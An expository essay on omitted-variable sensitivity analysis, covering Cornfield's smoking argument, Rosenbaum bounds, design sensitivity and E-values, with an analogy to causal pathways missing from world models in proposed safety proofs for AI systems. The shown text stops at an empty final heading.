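# Omitted-variable sensitivity analysis and the strength of pathways left out of a safety proof

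## The question, and the background it needs

In the study of cause and effect, sensitivity analysis means working out how much a conclusion changes as one relaxes an untestable assumption by stated amounts. Statisticians developed it for studies in which they could not run an experiment and had to worry about causes they had not measured. Much the same worry applies to a mathematical proof that an AI system is safe, because the proof holds only relative to a description of the world, and that description may omit something that matters. The statistical work is much older and began with research on smoking.

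### Smoking and the hidden trait

By the late 1950s, several large studies had found far more lung cancer among smokers than among non-smokers. In one, the epidemiologists Hammond and Horn counted 397 cases among roughly 79,000 smokers and 51 among roughly 109,000 non-smokers. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) derives a risk ratio (smokers' risk divided by non-smokers' risk) of 10.7 from those counts.

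The evidence on smoking and lung cancer did not come from an experiment, because no one could assign people to smoke. In a randomized trial, a coin flip decides who gets the treatment, so the two groups match on average in everything, including factors nobody measured. Researchers use "treatment" for anything they suspect of having an effect, so here smoking is the treatment and lung cancer is the "outcome". An unmeasured confounder is a factor missing from the data that influences both the treatment and the outcome, and so distorts the estimated effect.

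Ronald Fisher, the statistician who had made random assignment central to experiments, proposed that some feature of the genotype both inclined people to smoke and gave them cancer. He could not say which feature, as Poole points out in *On the Origin of Risk Relativism* (2010), but his authority gave the idea considerable influence. If he was right, giving up cigarettes would not protect anyone from cancer.

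Collecting more data of the same kind could not settle the matter. As Wu and Li (2023) note in *Sensitivity Analysis for Quantiles of Hidden Biases in Matched Observational Studies*, the data do not in general determine the causal effect when there is an unmeasured confounder. Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues (1959), in *Smoking and lung cancer*, therefore granted that Fisher's trait might exist and worked out how strong it would have to be to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer.

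Suppose smoking does nothing at all and a yes-or-no trait does all the damage. Smokers then get more cancer only because more of them carry the trait. If smokers have nine times the risk, the trait must be at least nine times as common among them:

(share of smokers with the trait) ÷ (share of non-smokers with the trait) ≥ 9

If the trait is the only cause of the disease, cancer rates are proportional to the share of carriers, so a ninefold difference in risk requires a ninefold difference in that share. Any cancer among people without the trait dilutes the contrast, and the difference in carriers has to be larger to make up for it. Suppose the trait multiplies a person's risk by twenty and 5% of non-smokers carry it. If 45% of smokers carry it, which is nine times the share among non-smokers, their risk is only 4.9 times as high. For their risk to be nine times as high, about 87% of smokers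 would have to be carriers, more than seventeen times the share among non-smokers. The trait must therefore be at least nine times as common among smokers, and in realistic cases the ratio must be higher.

The ratio above concerns the link between the trait and smoking. Similarly, for the link between the trait and cancer, carriers must have at least nine times the risk of non-carriers. Cornfield and colleagues asserted something close to this in their summary, writing that the hypothetical agent would have to be at least as strongly associated with lung cancer as cigarettes are, but they did not prove it. Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, credits the proof to Schlesselman (1978). Much later, the E-value combined the two links in a single number.

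### Strength, tipping point, plausibility

In 1959, Cornfield and colleagues followed three steps that every later method of this kind repeats. They defined the omitted factor's strength as how much more common it is among the treated. They solved for the tipping point, the smallest strength that would overturn the conclusion. Then they argued, using knowledge from outside the study, that no real factor was likely to be that strong.

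The measure of strength determines which candidate confounders an analyst can rule out. Poole shows this with a trait that Lilienfeld, one of Cornfield's co-authors, had measured. Of 903 smokers, 18 reported that they very often felt like smashing things for no good reason, against 7 of 903 non-smokers. "Bad temper" was 2.6 times as common among smokers, a ratio far too small to explain their excess risk of lung cancer. But smokers' risk of dying of coronary artery disease was only 1.7 times that of non-smokers. By the ratio test, bad temper could still account for all of that excess, and Lilienfeld thought it might.

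Subtraction gives a different answer. Over 44 months, about 3.2% of the smokers and 1.9% of the non-smokers in Hammond and Horn's study died of coronary disease, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. Bad temper was 1.2 points more common among the smokers. Even if it had killed everyone who had it within those 44 months, it could not have accounted for the whole difference in deaths. The two figures are close, but no one supposes that bad temper is that deadly, so in practice it falls far short of explaining the difference. Poole conjectures that neglect of this subtraction delayed agreement that smoking causes heart disease, which the US Surgeon General did not state without qualification until 1979.

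Cornfield's version of the tipping-point calculation needs only the observed risk ratio and the assumption that the treatment has no effect. It applies to every yes-or-no trait, including traits nobody has thought of. It can also allow for sampling error by using the lower end of the confidence interval in place of the observed ratio. Zhang and Small (2026), in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, take a later study in which Hammond matched 36,975 smokers to similar non-smokers and found a ratio of 9.17, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.04 to 18.28. At the lower end, a hidden trait would have to be at least five times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the association without any effect of smoking.

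After such a calculation, a critic who wants to dismiss the finding has to propose a factor of the required size, rather than just say that some other factor might be responsible. Milo Schield, in an editorial that collects tributes to Cornfield, describes this as a shift in the burden of proof. He also quotes the epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke, who calls the 1959 derivation the possible "starting point of all sensitivity analyses" but cautions that a large ratio shows only that strong confounders are hard to think of, not that none exist.

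Whether a strong enough trait is plausible is a matter of judgement, not algebra. For smoking, the judgement that it was implausible held up well. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, recalls that heavy smokers had about 60 times the risk of non-smokers, and nobody could suggest a trait that could account for this. The statistician Samuel Greenhouse, whom Schield also quotes, reports Cornfield's further argument that researchers would probably have noticed such a strong link between the trait and smoking long before they noticed the link between smoking and cancer. Half a century later, genetic evidence showed that variants on chromosome 15 affect both smoking behaviour and, separately, lung cancer, so Fisher was right that such a factor existed. But Zhang and Small report that, at a fixed level of smoking, people with two copies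 of the variant have only 1.7 times the odds of lung cancer of people with none, far below the required nine.

The same reasoning can fail badly. In 1976 Ewan Cameron and Linus Pauling compared 100 terminal cancer patients who took large doses of vitamin C with 1,000 similar patients who did not. The vitamin group survived about 210 days on average and the others about 50. Allowing for chance, a hidden difference between the groups would have had to account for about 100 days of survival to explain the result away. The comparison did leave out such a difference. It did not adjust for the stage of the disease or the sites to which it had spread, and William DeWys of the National Cancer Institute found evidence that doctors had declared the vitamin patients terminal much earlier in their illness. Randomized trials later found no benefit. The tipping point was large and correctly calculated,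 but it was wrong to judge that nothing so strong could be missing from a study that had not adjusted for some of the most obvious predictors of survival.

A small tipping point does not always undermine a finding. Zhang and Small compare two studies. In one, pregnant women with a medium caffeine intake had 2.3 times the risk of a baby of low birth weight, but the confidence interval reached down to 1.1, so a very slight hidden difference between the mothers could account for the finding. A later trial that switched some coffee drinkers to decaffeinated coffee found no effect on birth weight. The other study looked at people who had lost a spouse or child in a car crash four to seven years earlier, and was limited to drivers who were not at fault. The bereaved were more often depressed than their matched controls, and an unexplained difference of 6 percentage points would have been enough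 to undo the result. But a crash that someone else causes is close to random, so it is hard to see what would produce even a 6-point difference. The size of a tipping point is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the comparison arose and what it already accounts for.

### Safety proofs and the pathways they lack

Developers mostly check AI systems by testing them, and tests can miss problems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that systems in safety-critical uses should instead come with a quantitative safety guarantee, and defines a family of approaches that would provide one. Each approach has three components.

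- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. Given an output, it yields what would happen next, often as probabilities.
- The **safety specification** is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. It can take the form of a limit on the probability of some harm, and the authors want that limit to reflect society's view of acceptable risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation.
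- The **verifier** produces the guarantee: a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or failing that a bound on the probability that it does not.

A guarantee about harm needs a world model, because whether a controller's command hurts anyone depends on what happens outside the controller. Without a world model, a verifier can prove only facts about inputs and outputs, such as that the controller never issues a certain command.

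Suppose an AI system runs the pump that fills an acid tank. Its world model contains equations relating the pump commands, the rate at which the plant draws off acid and the level in the tank, along with probabilities of sensor faults. The specification allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that acid reaches the floor where people work (the tolerated risk). In the model, acid can get there only if the tank overflows, and the verifier proves that the chance of this is at most 1 in 100,000 per year (the proven risk). The safety margin is the difference between the two risks.

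Now suppose the controller holds the level steady by switching the pump on and off many times a minute. Every abrupt stop sends a pressure wave, called water hammer, through the pipe, and after some months a joint cracks. Acid spills onto the floor even though the tank has never overflowed. The proof contains no mistake, but its world model didn't include a pipe that could break. An omitted pathway is a causal route like this one, from the system's output to harm, that the world model leaves out.

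Omissions like this have already let attackers break into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the underlying hardware, as Dalrymple and colleagues note. As a safeguard, their definition of a guaranteed safe system says that the world model should cover "all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment" that bear on the specification. Where feasible, the model should over-approximate these effects, allowing for more than can really happen so that errors fall on the cautious side.

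This demand has limits. Dalrymple and colleagues say elsewhere that the model need not be a "complete" model of the world, since the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. The acid plant's model can leave out the colour of the tank, but it must include every route by which acid reaches the floor. Nobody can confirm that it does by inspecting the model, just as Cornfield could not find Fisher's gene by inspecting the mortality tables. Over-approximation helps with quantities the modellers have included but may have got wrong, for example by letting the draw-off rate take any value in a generous range, but it does not account for a pipe they never thought to include.

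Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Part of their reply is that a world model can represent its own uncertainty, which the guarantee then reflects. In a footnote, they sketch how an assumed chance of model error at each step would weaken the guarantee. They add that every strategy for making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is a fair defence of having a model, but it is weaker for the assumption that no other route to harm exists, which is seldom stated where anyone could examine it and is instead implied by what the modellers left out.

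Epidemiologists faced that problem in 1959 and resolved it without identifying the missing factor. The question is whether anyone can carry out Cornfield's three steps for a pathway that a world model lacks: define a measure of its strength, solve for the strength at which the safety claim fails, and judge whether a real pathway could be that strong. Cornfield started with an observed ninefold excess of cancer, and a rival explanation had to account for all of it. The acid plant has no accidents to explain, and its safety claim fails if a cracking pipe adds enough risk to use up the margin between the proven risk and the tolerated risk.

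## Rosenbaum bounds: hidden bias in matched comparisons

Cornfield's calculation concerns a yes-or-no trait and a ratio of two risks. In 1987 the statistician Paul Rosenbaum extended the idea to studies that compare matched individuals. He set a limit, Γ (gamma), on how far people's true chances of treatment may depart from the chances the analysis assumes, whatever causes the departure. A safety proof also relies on assumed probabilities that an omitted factor could shift, so Γ is a natural candidate for measuring the strength of an omitted pathway.

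### From a coin flip to a bounded bias

Matching pairs each treated person with an untreated person who looks the same on everything the researchers measured. Hammond paired each man who smoked 20 or more cigarettes a day with a non-smoker who was similar across a broad range of demographic, occupational and health characteristics. If nothing else affected who smoked, either man in a pair would have been equally likely to be the smoker, and researchers could analyse the study as if a coin flip had decided which of them smoked.

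A hidden trait biases the coin. In Rosenbaum's model, two people who are alike on the measured traits may still differ in their odds of treatment, but by a factor of at most Γ. (Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 60% means odds of 1.5.) At Γ = 1 the coin is fair. At Γ = 2 one person may have up to twice the other's odds. Heng and Kang (2024), in *Generalized Rosenbaum Bounds Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies with Treatment Doses*, write the model as

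log(odds of treatment) = g(x) + γu, with u between 0 and 1

Here x stands for the measured traits, g can be any function, and u combines all the hidden factors into one score. Γ is e raised to the size of γ. Two matched people share the same x, so g(x) cancels when one compares them and the analyst never needs to know it. (A related method, the marginal sensitivity model, instead limits how much one person's own odds change once the hidden factor is taken into account.)

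A limit on odds translates into a limit on probabilities. Let A and B be the two members of a pair, with treatment odds a and b. Exactly one of them got the treatment, and the chances that it was A or B stand in the ratio a to b, so

P(A is the treated one) = a ÷ (a + b)

If A had a 60% chance of smoking and B a one-in-three chance, their odds are 1.5 and 0.5, and A is the smoker with probability 75%. Under the model, a lies between b/Γ and Γb, which gives

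1/(1+Γ) ≤ P(A is the treated one) ≤ Γ/(1+Γ)

Suppose the treatment has no effect and exactly one of the two dies. That person, A, would have died whichever of them got the treatment, so the inequality limits the probability that A is the treated one. If smoking is harmless, the probability that the smoker is the one who dies is at most 2/3 at Γ = 2 and at most 6/7 at Γ = 6.

These bounds suit a treatment that people either get or do not get. Many researchers have also applied them to doses by considering only which partner in each pair had the higher dose. Heng and Kang prove that no model in a broad class implies these bounds when doses are continuous. If a hidden trait makes people smoke more, partners who smoke 2 and 40 cigarettes a day probably differ more in that trait than partners who smoke 18 and 20, so using the same Γ for both pairs makes little sense. Their generalized bounds account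 for the gap between doses.

### The smoking pairs

In 36,853 of Hammond's 36,975 pairs, both men had the same outcome. Those pairs don't affect the comparison, because swapping the labels "smoker" and "non-smoker" would leave the number of deaths in each group unchanged. In the other 122 pairs, exactly one man died of lung cancer, the smoker in 110 pairs and the non-smoker in 12. Rosenbaum analyzes these figures in his textbook *Observational Studies*, and *Package ‘rbounds’* (Keele, 2022) uses them as an example for free software that does the calculation.

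Suppose smoking is harmless and hidden bias is no stronger than Γ. In the worst case, the results would then behave like 122 tosses of a coin that lands on "smoker" with probability Γ/(1+Γ). The worst-case p-value is the probability that this coin lands on "smoker" at least 110 times. By convention, researchers reject the hypothesis of no effect when the p-value is below 0.05.

| Γ | Highest chance that the smoker is the one who died | Worst-case p-value |
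|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | about 3 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.023 |
| 5.5 | 0.846 | 0.052 |
| 6 | 0.857 | 0.097 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.230 |

With no hidden bias, chance is not a serious explanation for the 110 to 12 split. If, in every pair, the man who was going to die of lung cancer had five times his partner's odds of being the smoker (Γ = 5), the split would still be surprising, but at Γ = 6 it would not be. The tipping point, where the p-value crosses 0.05, is Γ ≈ 5.47. Common approximations to the coin-tossing formula shift these figures slightly. One gives a p-value of 0.03 at Γ = 5 and a tipping point near 5.4, while *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (Lin, Fogarty and Xu, 2026) reports a tipping point of 5.59.

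Zhang and Small report a ratio of 9.17 for this study, with a confidence interval that starts at 5.04. Both numbers follow from the same arithmetic. The ratio is 110/12, so a coin with Γ = 9.17 would on average produce exactly the observed split. The lower end of the interval is the Γ at which the worst-case p-value is 0.025, a stricter standard than 0.05.

Wu and Li point out that, if the treatment has no effect, the tipping point is also a 95% lower confidence limit on the largest hidden bias in the study. Anyone who believes that smoking is harmless should therefore be 95% confident that, in at least one pair, the two men's odds of smoking differed by a factor of more than about 5.5.

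Other studies are much more fragile than Hammond's. *Design sensitivity in observational studies* (Rosenbaum, 2004) contrasts it with a study that linked coffee to heart attacks, whose result a Γ of about 1.3 is enough to overturn. Lin and colleagues compared 206 frequent binge drinkers with people who never binge, and found tipping points between 2.1 and 2.4 for three measures of blood pressure.

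### Splitting Γ into two links

Γ describes only the link between the hidden trait and treatment. For the link between the trait and the outcome, the worst-case calculation assumes that the person with the worse outcome always has the trait. Critics usually have in mind something weaker, such as a gene that makes both smoking and cancer somewhat more likely. In 2009 Rosenbaum and Jeffrey Silber showed how to express one Γ as a combination of the two links, a step known as amplification. *Confounding Heterogeneity in Multivariate Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies* (Frazier, Heng and Zhou, 2026) restates the result.

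Take a pair in which one man has the trait, the other lacks it, and exactly one dies. Let Λ (lambda) be the odds that the man with the trait is the smoker. Let Δ (delta) be the odds that he is the one who dies, if smoking does nothing. The smoker is the one who dies if the man with the trait both smokes and dies (relative weight ΛΔ) or if his partner does both (weight 1). The non-smoker is the one who dies if the man with the trait smokes and his partner dies (weight Λ), or the reverse (weight Δ). The odds that the death falls on the smoker are therefore

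Γ = (ΛΔ + 1) ÷ (Λ + Δ)

With Λ = 3 and Δ = 5, this is 16/8, so a trait that triples the odds of treatment and multiplies the odds of the worse outcome by five has the same effect as Γ = 2. So does a trait with Λ = 2.5 and Δ = 8, or one with Λ = 5 and Δ = 3. The worst-case p-value is the same for all of them, so an analyst who has computed it for one Γ can apply it to every pair of Λ and Δ that gives that Γ. To reach the tipping point of the smoking study, a trait linked equally strongly to treatment and outcome would need to multiply both odds by nearly 11, compared with about 2.1 in the coffee study.

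The formula also implies that both Λ and Δ must be larger than Γ. Even if Δ is so large that the trait practically determines who dies, Λ must still slightly exceed Γ, and the same holds with the two reversed. This rules out the chromosome 15 variant as an explanation for Hammond's result, which requires a Γ of about 5.5. The variant has only a 1.7-fold link to lung cancer, so it could not produce a Γ above 1.7 even if it completely determined who smoked.

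An omitted pathway in a safety proof also has two links. For the pathway to cause harm in the acid plant, the pump commands must strain the pipe, and the strained pipe must leak acid onto the floor. Showing that either link is weak is enough to bound the harm, even if the other link is never measured.

### Design sensitivity

A study may have a low tipping point because it is small. Adding pairs will then raise the tipping point, but only up to a limit, which Rosenbaum named the design sensitivity. Chance variation shrinks as a sample grows, but hidden bias does not, so in a very large study the result of a sensitivity analysis depends almost entirely on bias.

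Rosenbaum defines the limit for a favourable situation in which the treatment works and there is no hidden bias, although the analyst cannot know this. As the number of pairs grows, the probability of rejecting "no effect" approaches 1 at any Γ below the design sensitivity and 0 at any Γ above it. For yes-or-no outcomes in matched pairs, the design sensitivity is q/(1−q), where q is the share of informative pairs in which the treated member has the bad outcome. At that Γ, hidden bias is just large enough to produce the share q without any treatment effect.

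If Hammond's 110 to 12 reflects the true long-run ratio, the design sensitivity is 9.17. A study ten times as large with the same split would have a tipping point of about 7.8, and no sample size would raise it above 9.17. The limit is much lower for weak effects. *Randomization Inference for Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes* (2026) gives an example in which treatment adds 4 percentage points to an outcome with a baseline of 13%. The design sensitivity is 1 + 0.04/0.13, or 1.31, so a larger sample would not help much. The article concludes that observational studies cannot establish very small relative effects with confidence, because researchers could rarely be sure that the remaining hidden biases were even smaller. It adds that design sensitivity is most useful before a study begins, since a value calculated afterwards from the study's own results is subject to the same errors as those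 results.

Researchers can also raise the limit by measuring more outcomes or choosing a different statistical test. In an example of Rosenbaum's with three controls for each treated person and three dose levels, the design sensitivity is 2.82 with one outcome and 3.48 with three imperfectly correlated outcomes that the treatment affects equally. The choice of test can matter even more. *An exact adaptive test with superior design sensitivity in an observational study* (2012) gives an example with 500 matched pairs and a true effect of three-quarters of a standard deviation. In a sensitivity analysis, the standard Wilcoxon signed rank test had a 2% chance of detecting the effect, compared with 87% for an adaptive test. Some studies may therefore look fragile because of the test used rather than the evidence.

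Design sensitivity was harder to work out when each treated person had several controls, because the conventional method gives no simple formula. *Tilted sensitivity analysis in matched observational studies* (2025) derives a simple formula for a modified version of the analysis, which lets researchers apply what they have learned about paired designs.

### The worst case in every pair

The most common complaint about Rosenbaum bounds is that they are too pessimistic. Lin and colleagues point out that if the hidden trait in Hammond's study is a risk allele, the calculation implies that in all 122 informative pairs the man who died carried the allele and his partner did not, and that carrying it always multiplied the odds of smoking by the full Γ. But the variants that geneticists have linked to lung cancer change the odds of the disease by about 30% for one copy, so many pairs would contain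 two carriers or none, and in some the carrier would be the survivor.

Part of the pessimism comes from applying the maximum bias everywhere. Suppose that peer pressure made one man practically certain to smoke. Γ would then have to be close to infinite to cover the whole study, even if which man smoked was nearly a coin flip in every other pair. Wu and Li therefore limit the quantiles of the hidden bias. They assume that the bias stays below a limit in all but a stated share of the matched sets, and they allow unlimited bias in the rest.

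Wu and Li's example has 512 matched sets, each with one smoker and two non-smokers, and the outcome is cadmium in the blood. The conventional tipping point is 82.44, but only one set needs a bias that large. Wu and Li show that to explain the result away, at least 10% of the sets would also need biases above 72.52, at least 30% above 46.90, and at least 70% above 11.66. All of these conditions must hold together, which makes hidden bias much harder to believe as an explanation. The 95% confidence level covers them jointly, with no correction for having looked at several quantiles.

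Quantiles offer less protection when the outcome is rare. In Hammond's study, a limit on hidden bias that holds in 99.9% of the 36,975 pairs can be exceeded in the other 37. In the worst case, all 37 are among the 110 pairs in which the smoker died. The remaining 85 informative pairs then split 73 to 12, and the tipping point falls from about 5.5 to about 3.6. Because a tiny share of all pairs can be a large share of the informative ones, an analyst has to ask how many informative pairs could exceed the limit.

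*Sharpening the Rosenbaum Sensitivity Bounds to Address Concerns About Interactions* (Heng and Small, 2020) examines a more specific reason for bias to vary. A hidden gene may affect behaviour strongly in one measured environment and weakly in another. Γ then describes only the pairs in which the gene acts most strongly. Suppose Γ is 3 in that environment, and the gene's effect on the log-odds of treatment is a quarter as large in the other. In the weaker environment, the odds can differ by a factor of at most 3 to the power ¼, or 1.32. Applying 3 to all the pairs exaggerates how fragile the conclusion is. To use the sharper bounds, however, the analyst must also supply a number for how much the gene's effect varies, which the data do not reveal either.

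The assumption of perfect alignment between the hidden trait and the outcome is a separate source of pessimism, and Lin and colleagues relax it. They treat the trait as random and require everyone's probability of having it to lie between g and 1 − g. At g = 0 the method reduces to Rosenbaum's. At g = 0.1, the worst case is that the man who died carries the allele with probability 0.9 and his partner with probability 0.1. He is then the only carrier in 81% of the pairs, his partner is the only carrier in 1%, and in the remaining 18% the two men are alike and the coin is fair. The chance that the smoker is the one who died is at most

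0.81 × Γ/(1+Γ) + 0.18 × ½ + 0.01 × 1/(1+Γ)

Γ must reach 14.45 before this chance equals the one the conventional analysis gives at Γ = 5.59. A less restrictive version limits only the average of the hidden trait and allows the trait to take values between "carrier" and "non-carrier". The corresponding Γ in that version is 8.84. In the carrier version, no value of Γ can overturn the result if g is above roughly 0.15.

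A small amount of randomness makes the study look far more robust, but the gain depends on g. For the chromosome 15 variants, evidence suggests that the alignment is much weaker than 0.9 against 0.1, so g = 0.1 is, if anything, too cautious. We have no such evidence for a factor that nobody has identified, so only g = 0 is safe. The same caution applies to omitted pathways.

*Reconciling Overt Bias and Hidden Bias in Sensitivity Analysis* (Heng, Shen and Wang, 2023) makes the analysis less pessimistic by using information researchers already have. Matching is seldom exact, so a smoker of 61 may be paired with a non-smoker of 58. Such differences can make Γ = 1 an unrealistic starting point, and earlier work showed how to find the smallest Γ compatible with them. Heng and colleagues add that the differences can also rule out the worst case. Suppose that in most pairs the man who died was the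 older of the two. In the worst case, the man who died always had the higher odds of smoking, so the smokers should be noticeably older than the non-smokers on average. If the average ages are almost equal, that pattern of hidden bias cannot have occurred.

The method finds the set of treatment probabilities that could plausibly have produced the observed imbalance in measured traits, and searches for the worst case only within that set. It needs no assumptions beyond Rosenbaum's except mild technical conditions, and it detects real effects more often, even after correcting for the extra statistical test. How much it helps depends on whether the measured traits are related to the outcome, because otherwise the worst case implies no particular imbalance to check.

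Frazier and colleagues consider studies of one treatment and several outcomes, and find that an analysis with a single Γ may understate how fragile the conclusion is. A conventional analysis does not distinguish between one hidden trait behind all the outcomes and a separate trait behind each. A single trait cannot easily explain all the results, because in many pairs the treated person does worse on one outcome and better on another. But if one unmeasured factor affects blood pressure and another affects cholesterol, each can be aligned with its own outcome. Frazier and colleagues therefore give each outcome its own Δ and, where the hidden factors are distinct, its own Λ. Some of the protection that researchers expect from measuring several outcomes, as in Rosenbaum's increase from 2.82 to 3.48, may depend on whether the outcomes share one hidden cause.

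## E-values: explaining away a risk ratio

Readers of a published study seldom have the matched pairs that Rosenbaum's method requires, but they can compute an E-value from a risk ratio alone, such as one given in the abstract. Suppose a hidden confounder is linked equally strongly to the treatment and to the outcome, with each link measured as a risk ratio. The E-value is the smallest ratio at which such a confounder could account for the whole association. *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) introduced the E-value and proposed that every observational study of cause and effect report it or another sensitivity analysis.

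### The bias factor

VanderWeele and Ding's main example is Victora and colleagues' study of infant deaths in Brazil. Infants fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of a respiratory infection as infants fed only breast milk, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 to 8.7. The study adjusted for age, birth weight, social status, family income and the mother's education, but not for smoking. Mothers who smoke may breastfeed less, and their infants may be more prone to fatal respiratory disease, so smoking could explain some of the association.

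Two numbers describe how strong such a confounder is. RR_EU, its link with the exposure (the treatment, here formula feeding), is how many times more common the confounder is among the exposed than among the unexposed. If 40% of formula-feeding mothers smoke and 20% of breastfeeding mothers do, RR_EU is 2. RR_UD, its link with the outcome, is how many times higher the risk of death is with the confounder than without it. If the confounder has more than two levels, RR_EU is the largest such ratio at any level, and RR_UD compares the most dangerous level with the safest. Both numbers describe the associations that remain after adjusting for everything the study measured.

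Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, proved that a confounder with these links can inflate a risk ratio by at most the bias factor

B = RR_UD × RR_EU ÷ (RR_UD + RR_EU − 1)

The true risk ratio is therefore at least the observed one divided by B.

The equation is easiest to understand from its worst case. Suppose that formula feeding is harmless, that smoking quadruples an infant's risk of death, and that smoking is twice as common among formula-feeding mothers. The two groups of infants differ most when every formula-feeding mother smokes and half of the breastfeeding mothers do. If an infant with a non-smoking mother has a risk of 1 unit, the formula-fed infants have a risk of 4 and the breastfed infants have an average risk of 2.5. The risk ratio is therefore 1.6, as the equation gives for ratios of 4 and 2. Dividing the observed 3.9 by 1.6 leaves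 a risk ratio of at least 2.4, with an interval from 1.1 to 5.4, so confounding by smoking of this strength could not fully account for the association.

Earlier methods usually assumed a single yes-or-no confounder with the same effect on exposed and unexposed people. Ding and VanderWeele's inequality needs none of these assumptions. The "confounder" can even be a collection of factors, with each level a combination of them. Their paper is titled "Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions", but they acknowledge that an analyst who claims that real confounders have links of, say, 4 and 2 is making an assumption.

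### Solving for the tipping point

To get the E-value, set both links equal to E and ask when the bias factor is as large as the observed risk ratio, RR:

E² ÷ (2E − 1) = RR

E² − 2·RR·E + RR = 0

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The quadratic's second solution can be ignored because it is below 1, and neither link can be below 1. For the infant deaths, E is 3.9 + √(3.9 × 2.9), or about 7.26. For the lower end of the confidence interval, 1.8, E is 3.0. When an exposure appears protective, with a risk ratio below 1, one inverts the ratio before computing E.

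A confounder with one link weaker than 7.26 can still explain the result away if its other link is far enough above 7.26. A confounder five times as common among formula-feeding mothers would have to multiply the risk of death by about 14, and one four times as common would have to multiply it by 117. A confounder less than 3.9 times as common could not explain the result away, however large its effect on mortality.

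That floor is Cornfield's condition, because B approaches RR_EU as RR_UD grows without limit. The condition allows one link to be infinite, which makes it easier for a confounder to meet. In Hammond and Horn's smoking study, a gene with both links equal to the observed ratio of 10.73 would meet it. But the gene's bias factor would be only 5.63, so smokers would still have at least 1.9 times the risk of non-smokers. To remove the association, both links would have to be about 21.

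| Exposure and outcome | Risk ratio (95% interval) | E-value for the estimate | E-value for the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and lung cancer | 10.73 (8.02–14.36) | 20.95 | 15.5 |
| Formula feeding and respiratory death | 3.9 (1.8–8.7) | 7.26 | 3.0 |
| Breastfeeding and the mother's ovarian cancer | 0.5 (0.3–0.8) | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Breastfeeding and childhood leukaemia | 0.80 (0.71–0.91) | 1.8 | 1.4 |

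VanderWeele and Ding consider the evidence that breastfeeding prevents respiratory deaths reasonably strong, but they are much less confident about leukaemia, because a factor linked to both breastfeeding and leukaemia by a ratio of 1.4 is quite believable. The leukaemia association has a smaller p-value than the ovarian cancer association (below 0.001 versus 0.006), so chance is a less likely explanation for the leukaemia result, even though a weaker confounder could produce it. A larger sample shrinks the p-value but, as with Γ, can raise the tipping point only so far.

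### Could, not must

A confounder as strong as the E-value could explain an association away, but it does not always do so. The bias factor assumes the worst case, in which every formula-feeding mother smokes. If 40% of formula-feeding mothers and 20% of breastfeeding mothers smoke, RR_EU is still 2, but a fourfold effect of smoking on deaths inflates the risk ratio by a factor of 1.38 instead of 1.6. VanderWeele's *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* gives a similar example for ovarian cancer, in which poverty doubles the risk and affects 10% of the women who breastfed and 20% of those who did not. The risk ratios linking poverty to breastfeeding and to cancer are both 2, above the 1.8 that could make the confidence interval include no effect, but the corrected interval, 0.33 to 0.88, still excludes it. VanderWeele advises against using the E-value for a confounder known to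 be rare.

Sjölander (2020) shows in *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* that the worst case is always logically possible at the E-value, so an analyst who knows nothing about how common the confounder is cannot improve on the E-value. For very strong links, the worst case may be impossible, because the data alone can rule out some of the effects that the bound allows.

The same E-value can also mean different things in different studies, depending on the outcome and on what the study adjusted for. VanderWeele and Ding compare two imaginary studies of breastfeeding that both have an E-value of 2.5. One adjusted for education, income, occupation, home ownership and wealth, and the other only for whether the mother had been to college. The first is more robust, because to explain away its result a hidden factor would need links of 2.5 beyond what all five measures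 account for. *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value* (VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur, 2019) notes that an E-value of 2 is more reassuring for death from any cause than for suicide, which has several known risk factors with risk ratios of 5 or even 10. Even a large E-value doesn't cover measurement error or biased selection of participants.

### When a study finds no meaningful harm

With safety claims, the worry is often that a confounder is hiding a harm rather than creating an association. The ordinary E-value is uninformative when a study finds no association, because there is nothing to explain away. But one can use the same formula to calculate how strong a confounder would have to be to hide a harm of a given size. To do this, one divides the smallest risk ratio that would matter by the observed ratio and uses the result in place of RR.

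VanderWeele and Ding apply this to a study of antidepressants in pregnancy by Huybrechts and colleagues. Infants whose mothers took the drugs had 1.06 times the risk of heart defects, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.22. Suppose a ratio of 1.20 would indicate meaningful harm. Then 1.20 ÷ 1.06 is 1.13, and the formula gives an E-value of 1.5. A factor that multiplies the risk of heart defects by 1.5, and is 1.5 times as common among women who did not take the drugs, could conceal a 20% increase in risk.

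This calculation starts from the study's best estimate, but a safety claim should also allow for chance by starting from the upper end of the interval. In this study the upper end is 1.22, so the data are compatible with a 20% increase even without confounding. They do support the weaker claim that the risk rises by less than half. The E-value for that claim is 2.2 from the estimate and 1.8 from the upper end.

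Small harms are hard to exclude in this way. If a study finds a risk ratio of exactly 1, a confounder with links of 3.4 could hide a doubling of the risk, links of 1.7 could hide a 20% increase, and links of 1.3 could hide a 5% increase. The confounding needed to hide a harm shrinks to zero as the harm does. VanderWeele therefore warns against using the E-value as evidence of "no effect". A low E-value for an apparent harm shows only that the evidence for the harm is weak, not that the harm is absent.

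Any claim of safety therefore needs a stated threshold. Mathur, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Website and R Package for Computing E-Values*, provide free tools that accept a threshold, and they suggest choosing it based on the scientific context. In the acid plant, the specification sets the threshold at 1 in 10,000 per year. The claim to test is that the true risk stays below that level. This is much closer to the antidepressant case than to the smoking case.

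### The dispute over E-values

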